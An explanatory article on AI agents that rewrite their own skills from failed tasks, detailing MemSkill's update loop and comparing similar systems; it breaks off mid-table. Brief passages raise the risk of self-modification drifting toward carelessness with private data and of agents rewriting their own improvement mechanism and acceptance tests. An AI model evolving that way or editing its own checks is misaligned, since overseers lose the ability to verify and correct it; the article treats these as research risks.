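# AI agents that revise their own skills from failures, and the risks of closed-loop self-modification

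## What does it mean for an agent to revise its own procedures?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks using tools such as a browser, a terminal or a file system. It reads the state of the task, takes an action, sees the result and repeats this until the task ends. The language model is called the base model, and its behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of learned parameters. An ordinary program called the harness supplies the model's prompts, runs the tools, keeps the memory and controls what happens next. *The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, defines the harness as the layer that governs what the model observes and which actions it can take. An agent with the same weights can therefore behave quite differently if someone changes the harness or the files it loads.

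Some agents now go back over tasks they failed and rewrite the procedures they work from. Most of these procedures are skills, which are saved, reusable procedures that the agent loads when a task calls for them. A skill is usually a short text file and sometimes code. *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*, a post by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes one format, in which each skill is a folder with a file named SKILL.md. The file starts with a name and a description, followed by the instructions. Under Agent Skills, the open standard that came out of this format, an agent reads only the names and descriptions at start-up and opens the full instructions when a task matches, so a large collection takes up little of its context window. An agent's skill library is the set of skills it keeps from one task to the next.

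### An assistant that loses dates

An assistant might talk with one person over many months. The conversations are too long to reread every time, so it writes short notes after each session and searches them when a question comes up. These notes are its memory bank, which stores facts about one person's history. In May the user mentions that she started a pottery class on the third, but the assistant records only that she takes the class. In July she asks when it began, and the assistant can't answer. The same thing happens with a dentist's appointment and then with a friend's wedding.

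Adding the missing date to the memory bank would fix only one answer, because the fault is in the rule for writing notes, which the assistant uses in every conversation.

*MemSkill* (Zhang, Long et al., 2026) describes a system that repairs rules of this kind. It starts with four skills: insert a memory, update one, delete one, or skip. The original insert skill calls for "new, durable facts" and for items that are "concise and specific", but it doesn't mention time, so a model can follow it correctly and still write a note with no date. After several rounds of revision on long conversations, the library also included a skill named Capture Temporal Context, which directs the model to record start times, end times, durations and sequences, and to avoid inferring any that the text does not state. The revised insert skill also calls for dates and time frames.

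A fixed procedure, by contrast, is a rule or routine that people wrote and that does not change with the agent's experience. The memory manager in *Memory-R2* (2026) follows a hand-written prompt with almost the same four operations (insert, update, delete, no change). The prompt limits each entry to 20 words and permits a deletion only when a new fact proves an old one false, not merely out of date. These rules may be good, and people can improve such rules later without the agent taking part. In April 2026, for example, the developers of Mem0, a widely used memory layer for AI assistants, released a version that only adds entries and never updates or deletes them. The assistants that run on Mem0 had no role in that change.

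### The steps of the loop

In a closed loop, the agent changes its procedures based on its results, and the new procedures then affect its next results. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Ren, 2026) reduces this cycle to two steps. A proposer writes candidate prompts, skills or memories, and a selection step accepts those that score higher. For the assistant with the lost dates, a fuller version of the cycle is as follows.

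1. **Act.** The assistant holds its conversations, writes notes under its current skills and answers questions from them.
2. **Score.** Something grades the answers. It may be a set of reference answers, the outcome of running a program, or another model's judgement.
3. **Collect failures.** The three questions about dates go into a store of hard cases, together with the notes the assistant retrieved and the answers it gave.
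4. **Diagnose.** A language model reads the hard cases and looks for a shared cause. The dates never reached the notes, so a better search of the notes would not have helped.
5. **Propose.** The model drafts a revision, perhaps a new skill for dates or an extra line in the insert skill.
6. **Test.** The assistant works with the revised library and receives a new score. The check that decides whether the revision stays is the acceptance test.
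7. **Keep or discard.** If the score holds up, the revised library becomes the current one. If it falls, the harness returns to an earlier saved version, which is a rollback.

Then the assistant goes back to work, and the next set of failures comes from an agent that records dates.

People have run these steps by hand for as long as they have written instructions for agents. Anthropic, for example, advises skill authors to try an agent on representative tasks, observe where it struggles, and build skills to address those gaps. The change is that agents now run the steps themselves. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) defines self-evolution by where the autonomy lies rather than by the algorithm. In a traditional pipeline, human engineers curate the data and schedule the updates, whereas a self-evolving agent learns continuously from its own interactions. *The Path to Recursive Self-Improving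 Agents* includes an intermediate grade for systems that diagnose faults and draft changes while humans validate and apply them, which it counts as a precursor to self-improvement rather than a case of it. Anthropic looks forward to agents that will create, edit and evaluate skills on their own.

The phrase "closed loop" can be confusing because it has more than one meaning. In the feedback sense, results alter procedures and procedures alter results. *CARE* (2026), a paper on customer-service agents, reports a taxonomy in which "closed-loop" systems operate with no human intervention. In its other two categories, a person either reviews each update or only oversees the process and controls deployment. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) treats closure as a matter of degree, depending on how much of the work of generating tasks, obtaining feedback,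 and proposing and committing changes the system does without outside help. The feedback sense is broader than CARE's and more useful for thinking about safety, because a loop with a human approver can still build new errors on old ones that the approver missed.

Retrying a task is different from revising a procedure. Suppose the assistant fails to find the date of the pottery class, then rereads the whole May conversation and gets it right. Its procedure hasn't changed, so it will miss the next date in the same way. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) would class this as scaling, which means getting better results from extra computation, typically with no lasting change to the system. Learning, by contrast, lastingly changes the system's state. Gong and colleagues draw a similar line between local improvement, which ends with the episode,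 and persistent adaptation, which carries over into later ones.

### The update rule

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, write the cycle in one line:

θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

Here θ (theta) stands for the parts of the agent that can change. Shao and colleagues list four: the base model, the memory, the tools and the workflow, which is the arrangement of steps by which one or more agents carry out a task. The trajectory τ (tau) is the record of what the agent saw and did on one task, a sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on up to a final state. The feedback r comes from the environment or from the agent's own critique of its work. The function f takes all three and returns the changed parts, θ′. Over a series of tasks the rule repeats:

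θᵢ₊₁ = f(θᵢ, τᵢ, rᵢ)

The agent's current parts θᵢ influence what it does on task i and therefore influence τᵢ, which is then used to make θᵢ₊₁. Because of this loop, the agent learns from data that it partly produced itself.

For the assistant, θ is the skill library (together with the memory bank, which changes more often), τ is the record of a conversation and the questions that followed, and r is the grade on the answers. The third through seventh steps all belong to f. They cover the store of hard cases, the instructions for diagnosing them, the drafting of a revision and the acceptance test. The formula updates the agent after every task, while many systems wait and revise from a batch. MemSkill revises its skills every 100 training steps, so τ and r there have to stand for a collection of tasks.

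The rule does not guarantee that θ′ is better than θ. That depends on f, which people choose. Shao and colleagues describe the designer's goal as finding the f that maximises the sum of a utility u(τᵢ, rᵢ) over the tasks, where u is typically a function of the agent's performance. If u measures only correct answers, a revision that produces more of them counts as an improvement even if it also makes the agent careless with private information.

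The agent's parts, trajectories and feedback change from one task to the next, but f usually stays the same, so it has no subscript. In MemSkill, people wrote the prompts that diagnose failures and draft new skills. Those prompts allow only two types of new skill, insert and update, so the system will not propose a new kind of deletion however many failures it collects. An assistant built this way can get much better at recording dates without getting better at learning from its mistakes.

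### What an agent can change

The parts of an agent differ in how far a change to them reaches. In rising order:

| What changes | In the dates example | What the change affects |
|---|---|---|
| Stored facts | Add "class began 3 May" to the memory bank | Answers about one history |
| Skills | Add a rule for recording dates | Every task that loads the skill |
| Tools | Write a small program that turns "last Tuesday" into a calendar date | Every task that calls the tool |
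| Harness code | Search the notes by date before each answer | Every task the agent performs |
| Model weights | Train the base model on its own better notes | Every task, in any harness that uses the retrained model |
| The update procedure | Replace the method of diagnosis or the acceptance test | Every later revision |

Working examples exist at each level. Shao and colleagues examined or built on several systems, including Alita, which creates tools during its tasks and wraps them for reuse; AFlow, which searches for better workflows written as code; and Absolute-Zero, in which a single model invents coding tasks, attempts them and trains on the results. HyperAgents, at the bottom of the table, can edit its own source code, including the part that produces its improvements.

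The rows overlap. Anthropic's example of a skill, for filling in PDF forms, contains a Python script that extracts the form fields, so it is both a skill and a tool. Shao and colleagues have no separate category for skills and classify strategies distilled from past trajectories as memory. A skill for managing memory is also the memory bank's update procedure, because it determines how stored facts change. When MemSkill rewrites that skill, it changes this update procedure using a second one, which stays fixed. For this reason, *The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* describes such memory systems as a bridge toward higher-level self-improvement, but notes that most still rely on a loop specified from outside.

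Most of the systems discussed below stop at skills and tools for practical reasons. A text file is easy to read, compare with its earlier version and restore, and a developer who can reach the base model only through a paid interface can still edit the files around it. The same survey suggests that the last row is uncommon. It grades systems on a five-level scale. At level 3, a system proposes, applies and validates changes to its working parts under a fixed improvement mechanism. At level 4, it can also rewrite that mechanism within a bounded domain. Of the 81 methods in the survey's table of work on harnesses, 72 are at level 3 and 9 are at level 4. The table is a selection of representative work, so the proportion is only a rough guide.

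To cover agents that change how they improve, the survey writes the update rule as xₜ₊₁ = Impₜ(xₜ), where the improvement mechanism Imp is part of the state x that it updates. An ordinary skill-revising agent keeps the same mechanism, so Impₜ₊₁ = Impₜ. When the mechanism does change, better task performance is not enough to show what has improved. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) separates whether a system acts better from whether its new procedure teaches better, and an agent could pass the first test and fail the second. Wen (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, notes that repeated optimisation is not by itself recursive improvement, and finds that existing systems have improved how they produce updates only in limited settings.

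The idea nevertheless began with the last row of the table. Weng (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement*, traces it to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 described an "ultraintelligent machine" able to design better machines. Weng also cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2008 used the phrase "recursive self-improvement" for an AI that improves the machinery behind its own intelligence. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, another survey, connects today's agents with early research on programs that refer to themselves, on learning how to learn, and on the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. Work on language agents started at the other end of the table. In 2023, Reflexion had an agent criticize its own failed attempt in writing and read the criticism before trying again, and Voyager saved working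 pieces of code as skills while it played Minecraft. Neither changed the base model's weights, and both learned by a procedure that their developers had written.

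## How does a failed task become a revised skill?

Zhang and colleagues published MemSkill's formulas, prompts and some of the resulting skills, so a reader can follow every step from a wrong answer to a rewritten skill. They released the system in February 2026 and later revised the paper. The library starts with four skills: insert, update, delete and skip. A small neural network, the controller, picks a few skills for each stretch of a conversation. A language model, the executor, applies those skills and writes notes. Another language model, the designer, reads failures from time to time and edits the library. Training changes only the controller's weights. By default, the executor and the designer use the same base model.

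### Choosing skills for a stretch of text

During training each stretch is one session of dialogue, and in tests it is 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). For each stretch, MemSkill retrieves related notes from the memory bank. An embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that texts with related meanings get similar lists, converts the stretch and the notes into a list h. It also converts each skill's short description into a list uᵢ of the same length. The controller, trained on top of these embeddings, scores skill i by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products:

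zᵢ = h · uᵢ

A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The sum covers the skills currently in the library, so the designer can add more without anyone rebuilding the controller. A skill's score depends on its description, not on its detailed instructions. If the designer rewrites only the instructions, the score stays the same even though the skill now does something different.

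The controller picks several skills for each stretch, three during training, and it can't pick the same one twice. After each pick, the remaining probabilities have to be scaled up so that they again add up to one. The probability of an ordered choice a₁, …, a_K is therefore

P(a₁, …, a_K) = ∏ⱼ p(aⱼ) / (1 − p(a₁) − … − p(aⱼ₋₁))

Suppose the controller gives insert a probability of 0.50, update 0.30, delete 0.15 and skip 0.05 for the session about the pottery class. The probability of picking insert, then update, then delete is 0.50 × (0.30 / 0.50) × (0.15 / 0.20) = 0.225. The order update, insert, delete has a probability of about 0.161.

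In practice, the controller adds random noise from a Gumbel distribution to every score and takes the three skills with the highest totals. This gives the same probabilities as drawing the skills one at a time. Because of the noise, the controller sometimes tries skills that it rates low. *Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them* (2019) uses the same trick to sample whole sequences of text without repeats.

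The executor receives the stretch of text, the retrieved notes and the chosen skills, and writes all its changes in one call. It may take only the types of action that the chosen skills allow, so if the controller leaves out every update skill, the executor can't correct an old note during that stretch, even if the text plainly contradicts it.

### One grade for a whole conversation

After the last stretch, a language model answers questions about the conversation from the finished notes, and MemSkill grades the answers against reference answers. The reward can be another model's verdict or F1, which measures the word overlap between an answer and its reference on a scale from 0 to 1. F1 gives partial credit, so if the reference is "3 May" and the model answers "May", the score is 0.67 because the answer is correct but leaves out half of the reference.

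The controller may have made dozens of choices before that grade arrives. MemSkill assigns the final reward R to all of them, discounted slightly by distance from the end, so the choice at step t of T receives γᵀ⁻ᵗR, where γ is the discount factor. This is crude because a sensible choice in a conversation that went badly still gets a low reward. Over many conversations, though, skills that tend to produce useful notes should earn higher rewards on average.

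Zhang and colleagues turn grades into weight changes with proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement-learning method. It divides the probability of a past choice under the updated controller by its probability under the old one, then multiplies that ratio by how much better the result was than expected. MemSkill needs the probability of the whole ordered choice to calculate this ratio. The method also clips the ratio to a narrow band around one, so a single lucky conversation can't change the controller very much. With a band of 0.2 either way, a common setting, raising the probability of the example choice from 0.225 to 0.27 increases the training objective, but raising it further adds nothing.

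The controller can learn to pick the right skill only if the library contains it. Changing the weights on the four original skills cannot add an instruction to write down dates, so the designer has to add it.

### Which failures reach the designer

While the controller trains, MemSkill logs failed questions in a buffer of hard cases. Each entry holds the question, the retrieved notes, the model's answer, the reference answer, the reward and a count of failures. MemSkill removes entries when they get too old or the buffer is full, so the buffer reflects the current library's recent weaknesses.

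A language model can't usefully read every failure at once, so MemSkill ranks them by difficulty:

d = (1 − r) · c

Here r is the reward on the question, between 0 and 1, and c is the number of times the agent has failed that question within the buffer's window. The made-up cases below show how the two parts trade off.

| Question | Reward r | Failures c | Difficulty d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who came to the wedding? | 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
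| When did the pottery class begin? | 0.2 | 3 | 2.4 |
| Where is the dentist's office? | 0.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| What is the dog's name? | 1.0 | 6 | 0.0 |

The question about the pottery class ranks above the one about the dentist, although the agent got the dentist's address entirely wrong and the pottery date only mostly wrong. A question that the agent repeatedly gets half right ranks above both. Once the agent's answer is fully correct, the question scores zero regardless of past failures, so it drops to the bottom without anyone removing it. If the reward is pass or fail, as it can be for household tasks, every failed case has r = 0 and its difficulty equals its failure count.

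MemSkill clusters the questions by meaning, for instance with the k-means algorithm, and takes the most difficult cases from each cluster. Questions about when something happened tend to fall into one cluster and questions about where into another. Ranking alone could give the designer only one kind of mistake, because if dates are the most common problem, the top ten cases may all be about dates.

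Counting repeats makes sense if failures recur, and there is some evidence that they do. *DeepEdu-F* (2026), a paper on agents for education in Vietnam, reports 142 verified failures in a 500-task run. Of these, 115 (81%) resembled at least one later failure and 73 resembled at least five, even though the agent was adapting in between. An embedding model scored the resemblance, so similar failures may not share a cause. Still, an agent that treats each failure as new would probably rediscover the same weakness many times.

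An agent can also fail a question repeatedly because the reference answer is wrong. MemSkill learned its conversation skills on LoCoMo, a benchmark of ten long synthetic conversations. An audit by penfieldlabs (2026), *We audited LoCoMo*, found errors in 99 of 1,540 reference answers, or 6.4%. In one case, a speaker says "last Saturday" on a Thursday, and the answer key gives the Sunday. An agent that works out the date correctly loses marks every time, so c keeps rising. Human reviewers for *LazyMem* (2026), another memory system, checked 314 LoCoMo questions and found 19 faulty reference answers, or 6.1%. MemSkill trained on six of the ten conversations. If the errors are spread evenly, about 60 of its training questions have wrong reference answers, and the difficulty score moves them towards the top.

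Zhang and colleagues did remove one large source of impossible cases, the 446 LoCoMo questions that the conversation can't answer, because the missing evidence could make the training signal noisy. The right response to these questions is to decline. *ATANT v1.1* (2026), an analysis of memory benchmarks, points out that 444 of them have an empty reference answer, so a program that matches answers against references can't score them. Removing them seems reasonable, but it means the agent gets no reward for admitting that it doesn't know, so nothing in the loop directly favors skill revisions that preserve that habit.

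Choosing the most persistent failures also isn't standard practice in machine learning. *Learning from Failures* (2026), which is about training a model's weights, gives priority to questions that the model sometimes gets right. If every attempt fails, there may be no better attempt to reinforce, and the training signal can be zero. But a designer that reads text can compare one failed answer with its reference and see that a date is missing, even if it has never seen the agent succeed.

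It is less clear whether a moving buffer works better than a fixed pool. *EvoSkill-S1* (2026), which also revises skills from failures, collects its hard cases once, from runs made before any revision, and draws on that pool throughout. This keeps old failures available, while MemSkill's moving buffer can drop a case just because it is old. But a fixed pool can also keep supplying problems that an earlier revision already solved.

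In *ActiveSaddler*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether it helps to adapt the choice of which failures to work on. Their system revises an agent's harness and groups failures by the underlying weakness that a model diagnoses. A language model then scores each group on whether the failure still occurs, how fixable it looks, how widely a repair would help and how likely a repair is to break something else. The system usually works on high-scoring groups and sometimes runs unseen tasks to look for new weaknesses. Compared with a fixed order of tasks, using the same harness optimiser and budget, this raised the share of test tasks solved at the first attempt by 4.4 percentage points on GAIA2 and 7.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The comparison doesn't include MemSkill's difficulty score. Park and colleagues also found that broad categories can lump distinct failures together, which suggests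 a weakness in clustering questions by their wording, since an agent may fail on two questions beginning with "when" for unrelated reasons.

### Diagnosing before editing

The designer works in two stages, with a separate prompt for each. The diagnosis prompt describes how the memory system works and lists three places where it can fail:

- **Storage:** the executor never wrote the fact down.
- **Retrieval:** the fact is in the memory bank, but the search didn't find it.
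- **Memory quality:** there is a note, but it is too vague or incomplete to answer the question.

For each case, the designer checks whether the retrieved notes contain the answer. It then groups the cases into patterns, identifies a root cause for each and recommends a new skill, a refinement or no change. The prompt discourages changing skills over a retrieval failure unless the pattern repeats, since a better rule for writing notes won't fix a bad search.

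In the pottery class example, the retrieved note reads "She takes a pottery class", the reference answer is "3 May", and the assistant's answer is "in spring". The note exists but lacks the date, so this is a memory-quality failure. If several cases in the cluster are missing dates, the designer can recommend an instruction to record them.

Separating a storage failure from a retrieval failure is harder. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, a hard case includes the retrieved notes but not the whole memory bank. When the needed fact is missing from those notes, the designer has to infer whether the executor never stored it or the search missed it. The list of causes also omits a model misreading an accurate note and a wrong reference answer. One of the LoCoMo errors that penfieldlabs found shows how a wrong reference answer could mislead the designer. The answer key names a Ferrari 488 GTB,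 but in the conversation the speaker only calls the car a beauty, and the picture's caption mentions a red sports car. Compared with that key, an accurate note about a red sports car looks vague. The designer might respond by adding a skill for recording car models, even though the conversation never named one.

In the editing stage, the designer receives the diagnosis and the full text of the library. It can make up to three edits per round, adding skills or refining existing ones, or leave the library unchanged. For each new skill, it must state the purpose, when to use the skill, its constraints and the type of action it permits. The designer can't edit the same skill twice in a round or refine one it has just added. The prompt also bans labels such as "ENHANCED" and "ADVANCED", presumably because models tend to add them and they give the executor no information.

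These rules limit the form of a revision and how much it changes at once. A revision can follow them and still fail to improve the skill, and the controller has to use the new skill before anyone can tell whether it helps.

### Getting the controller to try a new skill

The controller has spent at least 100 training steps learning to use the old library. A new skill may start with a low score because the controller has no experience of it, and a skill can't affect the reward unless the controller picks it. MemSkill therefore temporarily raises the scores of all new skills together, so that their combined probability of being picked is at least 0.30 immediately after an update.

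Suppose the new skills start with a combined share of 0.10. Adding the same amount δ to each of their scores multiplies their odds by exp(δ). Their odds are 0.10 to 0.90, or about 0.111, and the target odds are 0.30 to 0.70, or about 0.429. The ratio is 3.86, so the gain has to be

δ = ln(3.86) ≈ 1.35

The push affects behaviour more than the jump from 0.10 to 0.30 suggests, because the controller picks three skills. If there is one new skill and the four old ones share the remaining probability equally, the push raises the new skill's chance of being among the three picks from about 36% to about 76%.

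The target falls linearly to zero over 50 training steps. MemSkill adds only the smallest gain that reaches the target, so it adds nothing if the controller has already learned to favour the new skill. Suppose the skill's natural share is still 0.10. At step 25 the target is 0.15, and a gain of about 0.46 is enough to reach it. From step 34 the target is below 0.10, so MemSkill adds no gain and the controller picks the skill at its natural share.

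### Keeping or discarding the revision

Each cycle on conversations lasts 100 training steps, after which the designer may edit the library again. To score a cycle, MemSkill averages the rewards from its last quarter, steps 76 to 100:

score = (r₇₆ + r₇₇ + … + r₁₀₀) / 25

Rewards can swing widely just after an update, so the early steps would be a poor guide. The push towards new skills also ends at step 50. By the time scoring begins, well after that, the controller is choosing skills without the push and has had time to learn when the new ones are useful.

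MemSkill saves a snapshot of the library after each round of edits. If a cycle fails to beat the best score so far, the system restores the best snapshot before the designer makes its next edits. This limits the damage from a harmful revision to one cycle of training, because the next revision can't build on it. After several cycles in a row without improvement, training stops and MemSkill returns the best library it found.

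The test is useful but doesn't isolate the effect of the edits. The controller keeps training throughout the cycle, so the reward may rise because the controller got better at choosing skills, even if the new skills contributed nothing. MemSkill also keeps or discards all the edits in a round together, so it can discard a good edit along with a bad one or keep a mildly harmful edit along with helpful ones. Since the rewards come from training questions, a higher score doesn't by itself show that the new library works on unfamiliar conversations. Zhang and colleagues checked that separately, on two conversations held out for the final test.

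A run on LoCoMo typically takes five or six rounds of revision and 8 to 12 hours on one graphics processor. It uses hundreds of millions of input tokens, mostly because the agent answers the training questions repeatedly to show whether it still fails. The designer accounts for a negligible share of this and runs for only a few minutes a round, so Zhang and colleagues suggest using a larger model for the designer and a smaller one for everything else.

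### What the revised skills look like

The published library for conversations has nine skills. Five are new. Of the other four, the designer rewrote insert and update and left the instructions for delete and skip unchanged. For household tasks, Zhang and colleagues trained a separate library in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator in which an agent carries out chores such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. That library ended with seven skills, three of them new. The table paraphrases one new skill from each library.

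| | Capture Activity Details (conversations) | Track Object Location (household tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Record what an activity was, where and when it took place, and who took part | Record where a needed object is and what state it is in |
| When to use it | The text mentions a particular activity or event with some context | The text mentions an object's place or state, and later steps depend on it |
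| How to apply it | Pick out the main elements and write a short, specific note | Write a note that links the object, its location and its state |
| Constraints | Include only details that the text states | Ignore objects that don't matter to the task, and update old location notes |
| Permitted action | Insert | Insert |

Both skills began from the same four general instructions but diverged because the failures in each setting were different. The agent has to answer questions about who did what and when in people's conversations, while in a simulated kitchen it needs to know, for example, that the mug is in the cabinet and still dirty. Neither skill contains an answer to any particular question, so each should be able to help with a new conversation or a new chore.

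They are also somewhat untidy. Track Object Location permits only insertions, yet one of its constraints is to update old notes, which the executor can do only if the controller also picks an update skill for the same stretch. Capture Activity Details overlaps with the revised insert skill, which also covers details of activities. A human editor would probably have fixed both problems. MemSkill has no step that checks a library for contradictions or duplicates, so such flaws can remain as long as they don't lower the score.

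### What the loop needs in order to run

MemSkill does all this before deployment. Once training ends, the controller and the library stop changing, and only the memory bank grows as new conversations arrive. An assistant built this way would keep taking notes about its user but wouldn't revise its skills when it forgot a date she had mentioned. To revise them, someone would have to collect new failures and run the training again. The designer and the base model stay fixed during both training and deployment.

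The loop also depends on outside knowledge of the right result. For conversations, this comes from reference answers, which supply the reward and let the designer identify what is missing. A person who asks her assistant when her class began usually can't provide a reference answer. For household tasks, the simulator reports whether the agent succeeded. Training on these tasks also uses recordings of expert play. MemSkill writes notes from some of these recordings, and the agent then attempts other tasks of the same type with those notes available.

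Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, tested agents without that outside knowledge. They ran three existing self-improvement systems, one of which revises skills, on tasks that each base model had failed three times in a row. The agents could learn only from failed attempts, without reference answers, scores or labels showing whether they had succeeded. After the revisions, the agents often solved some of the original tasks on a retry, but they improved little on unseen tasks, and some got worse.

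Misdiagnosis was part of the reason. Zhao and colleagues read the updates that one mid-sized model made to its skills and found a wrong or invented cause in 31% to 49% of them, depending on the benchmark. Other updates turned a narrow lesson into a general rule. For example, "Go back before a new search" became an instruction always to go back from a results page. But better diagnosis doesn't seem to be enough. When the researchers kept only the lessons that people had verified as correct, the agents recovered slightly more of the original tasks in all five set-ups tested, but in four of the five their final scores on new tasks were no better than with no lessons. Revealing the official scores and feedback also brought only limited gains on new tasks.

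Letting the agents learn from successful attempts helped considerably more. This casts some doubt on having a designer read only hard cases, as MemSkill's does, although MemSkill does use its successes in the rewards that train the controller.

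## How do other systems build the loop?

MemSkill learns from failures, scores answers against references, edits a library of text skills, and keeps a round of edits only if the training reward rises. Similar systems differ in what evidence the agent learns from, who judges whether a task went well, what the agent may edit, and what check a revision must pass. These choices are largely independent, so a system can collect the same failures as MemSkill but write its conclusions into memory without testing them.

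### Early systems

Reflexion (2023) applied its saved self-criticisms only to further attempts at the same task, so it was closer to an informed retry than to a lasting change of procedure. Voyager (2023) kept its Minecraft programs for later tasks. An automatic curriculum supplied goals, and the model wrote a program for each one and corrected it using feedback from the game. *EvoSkill* (Alzubi, Provenzano and colleagues, 2026) describes Voyager as storing the programs in a database and later searching for them by meaning. Voyager added a program to its library only after it had worked once in the game, which is a real but limited test because code that works in a forest may fail in a desert.

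ExpeL (2024) drew general lessons from many trajectories, both successful and failed. *Designer-RSI* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a graphic-design agent, describes ExpeL's memory as a single list of rules. ExpeL can add, revise or prune rules, and a running count of votes determines which rules last. A vote means that a model found the rule consistent with more of the evidence, but it doesn't show that the agent performs better with the rule in its prompt.

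### Lessons that go straight into memory

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan et al., 2025) is the simplest of the recent designs. It is built for agents that receive a stream of tasks and never see the correct answers. The harness finds the most similar past task and puts the lessons from it into the agent's prompt. When the agent finishes, the same base model reads the trajectory and labels it a success or a failure. It then writes up to three lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of advice. The model is prompted to explain why the approach worked if the task succeeded, or what went wrong and how to prevent it if the task failed.

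These lessons are strategies that apply to many tasks, so they function as skills, although Ouyang and colleagues call them memory. The harness adds them to the store without testing, merging or removing anything. Ouyang and colleagues chose this design to show what the lessons themselves contribute. It also has a practical advantage over MemSkill's design: it needs no reference answers, and the agent can keep learning while people use it.

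*Agentic Context Engineering* (ACE, 2025) divides the work among three roles. A Generator attempts the tasks, a Reflector extracts lessons from successes and errors, and a Curator turns the lessons into short entries for a growing playbook. An ordinary program, not a language model, merges the entries into the playbook. This helps preserve old advice, which a model may drop or blur when rewriting a long document to add something new. Du and colleagues list counters and the removal of duplicates as ACE's only checks on an update. These keep the playbook tidy, but nothing compares the agent's performance before and after a change.

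### Testing a revision before keeping it

Like MemSkill, EvoSkill learns from failures, but it tests each revision on separate questions. An executor attempts a batch of training tasks, and EvoSkill collects the answers that score below a threshold. A proposer reads the trajectories that led to those answers, alongside the correct answers, and recommends either a new skill or an edit to an existing one. A skill-builder then writes the files, which can include scripts. The proposer also sees a log of every earlier proposal and how much it raised or lowered the score, so it can avoid repeating failed ideas.

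EvoSkill keeps the k best versions it has found of the agent's instructions and skills, called programs, and revises them in turn. A new program joins the set if there is room or if it scores higher on the validation questions than the weakest member. When there is room, a revision can join even if it scores lower than the program it revises. For example, if the set has room for three programs and holds only the original, which scores 60%, a revision that scores 55% gets in, and EvoSkill will later build on it. The final output is still the program with the highest score, so a bad revision can waste effort without necessarily reaching the user. In one experiment, Alzubi and colleagues used only 17 validation questions, so a single question was worth about six percentage points.

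A later version, *EvoSkill v2* (2026), uses one agent to rewrite the skills. This agent keeps its state between rounds and sees several attempts at each training task. The system uses the skills from the last pass through the training data instead of choosing the pass with the best validation score. Choosing by that score would not have done better overall in the paper's experiments.

*SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) has the strictest check of the group. It treats a single skill document as something to train, much as engineers train a model's weights. By default, the agent attempts 40 tasks with the current document. An optimizer, which is another language model or a second copy of the same one, reads the failures and successes separately in groups of eight. It proposes adding missing rules based on the failures and writing down habits that already work based on the successes.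 It then merges the proposals, giving priority to those from failures, ranks the result and applies at most four edits. That limit falls to two as training goes on.

SkillOpt then scores the revised document on a separate set of tasks and keeps it only if

score(revised) > score(current)

A tie counts as a rejection. The optimizer receives the rejected edits and the score drops they caused for the rest of that pass through the training tasks. After every pass but the first, it compares results on the same 20 tasks under the previous document and the current one. It looks for tasks that used to succeed and now fail, then writes longer-term guidance in a section that ordinary edits can't change. This guidance has to pass the same test.

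In the runs that Yang and colleagues examined on six benchmarks, SkillOpt accepted only one to four edits on each, and the finished documents were under 2,000 tokens. A person can read a document that short in a few minutes, but not a store that grows by up to three lessons after every task.

### Learning only from what worked

Unlike EvoSkill, *SkillsVote* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lets only successful work change the skill library. A run might fail because of the skill, the agent's own decisions, a broken environment or a faulty grader, so SkillsVote keeps failures for diagnosis.

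After a task, SkillsVote uses a model to divide the trajectory into subtasks, each with one objective and one main source of evidence about its outcome. The model records whether each subtask succeeded and whether the credit belongs to a skill or to something the agent worked out for itself. A subtask can change the skill library only if it succeeded and contains a reusable discovery. SkillsVote groups discoveries that support the same change, then makes a small edit to the relevant skill, creates a new skill or does nothing.

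This step checks the evidence for a revision, but SkillsVote does not rerun tasks with the edited skill before adding it to the library, so a sound discovery can still become a badly worded instruction. As a second safeguard, a separate agent searches the library before each task and passes on only a small set of relevant skills. On the hard tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, giving the agent the whole library it had built during the test led to gains of 3.3 points and losses of 6.7. With the search step, gains and losses were both 6.0 points.

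### Training the editor

In the systems above, people wrote the prompts that turn experience into edits, and those prompts stay the same. *SkillOS* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the model that does the editing. It pairs an executor, whose weights stay fixed, with a curator trained with reinforcement learning. After each task, the curator reads the trajectory, a self-judged verdict on the outcome and some related skills. It can then insert, update or delete skills, and the harness applies its edits directly.

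The difficulty is that nobody can tell whether an edit was good until a later task needs it. SkillOS therefore trains on groups of related tasks, starting each group with an empty library. The curator's reward has four parts:

r = r_task + λ₁·r_call + λ₂·r_quality + λ₃·r_short

The main part of the reward, r_task, is the share of tasks after the first that the executor solves. The first doesn't count because the library was still empty. In a group of five tasks, solving three of the last four gives r_task = 0.75. The other parts reward edits that run without errors, skills that another model rates as useful, and a library that is short compared with the text the curator read. The λ values set their weights. SkillOS runs each group several times with different edits and compares each run's reward with the average, so the curator learns to make edits that improve later results.

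Training the curator improved the agent's performance. In ALFWorld's simulated household, an agent with a small model, Qwen3-8B, as its executor solved 47.9% of tasks without memory and 53.1% with an untrained Qwen3-8B as curator. The trained curator raised this to 61.2%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much more capable model, reached only 50.7% in the same role. This suggests that good editing depends on fitting the edits to what a particular executor can use, as well as on general ability.

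### The designs side by side

| System | Learns from | Who judges the outcome | What it may edit | Check on a revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion | Failures | Task feedback | Notes for the next retry | None before the retry |
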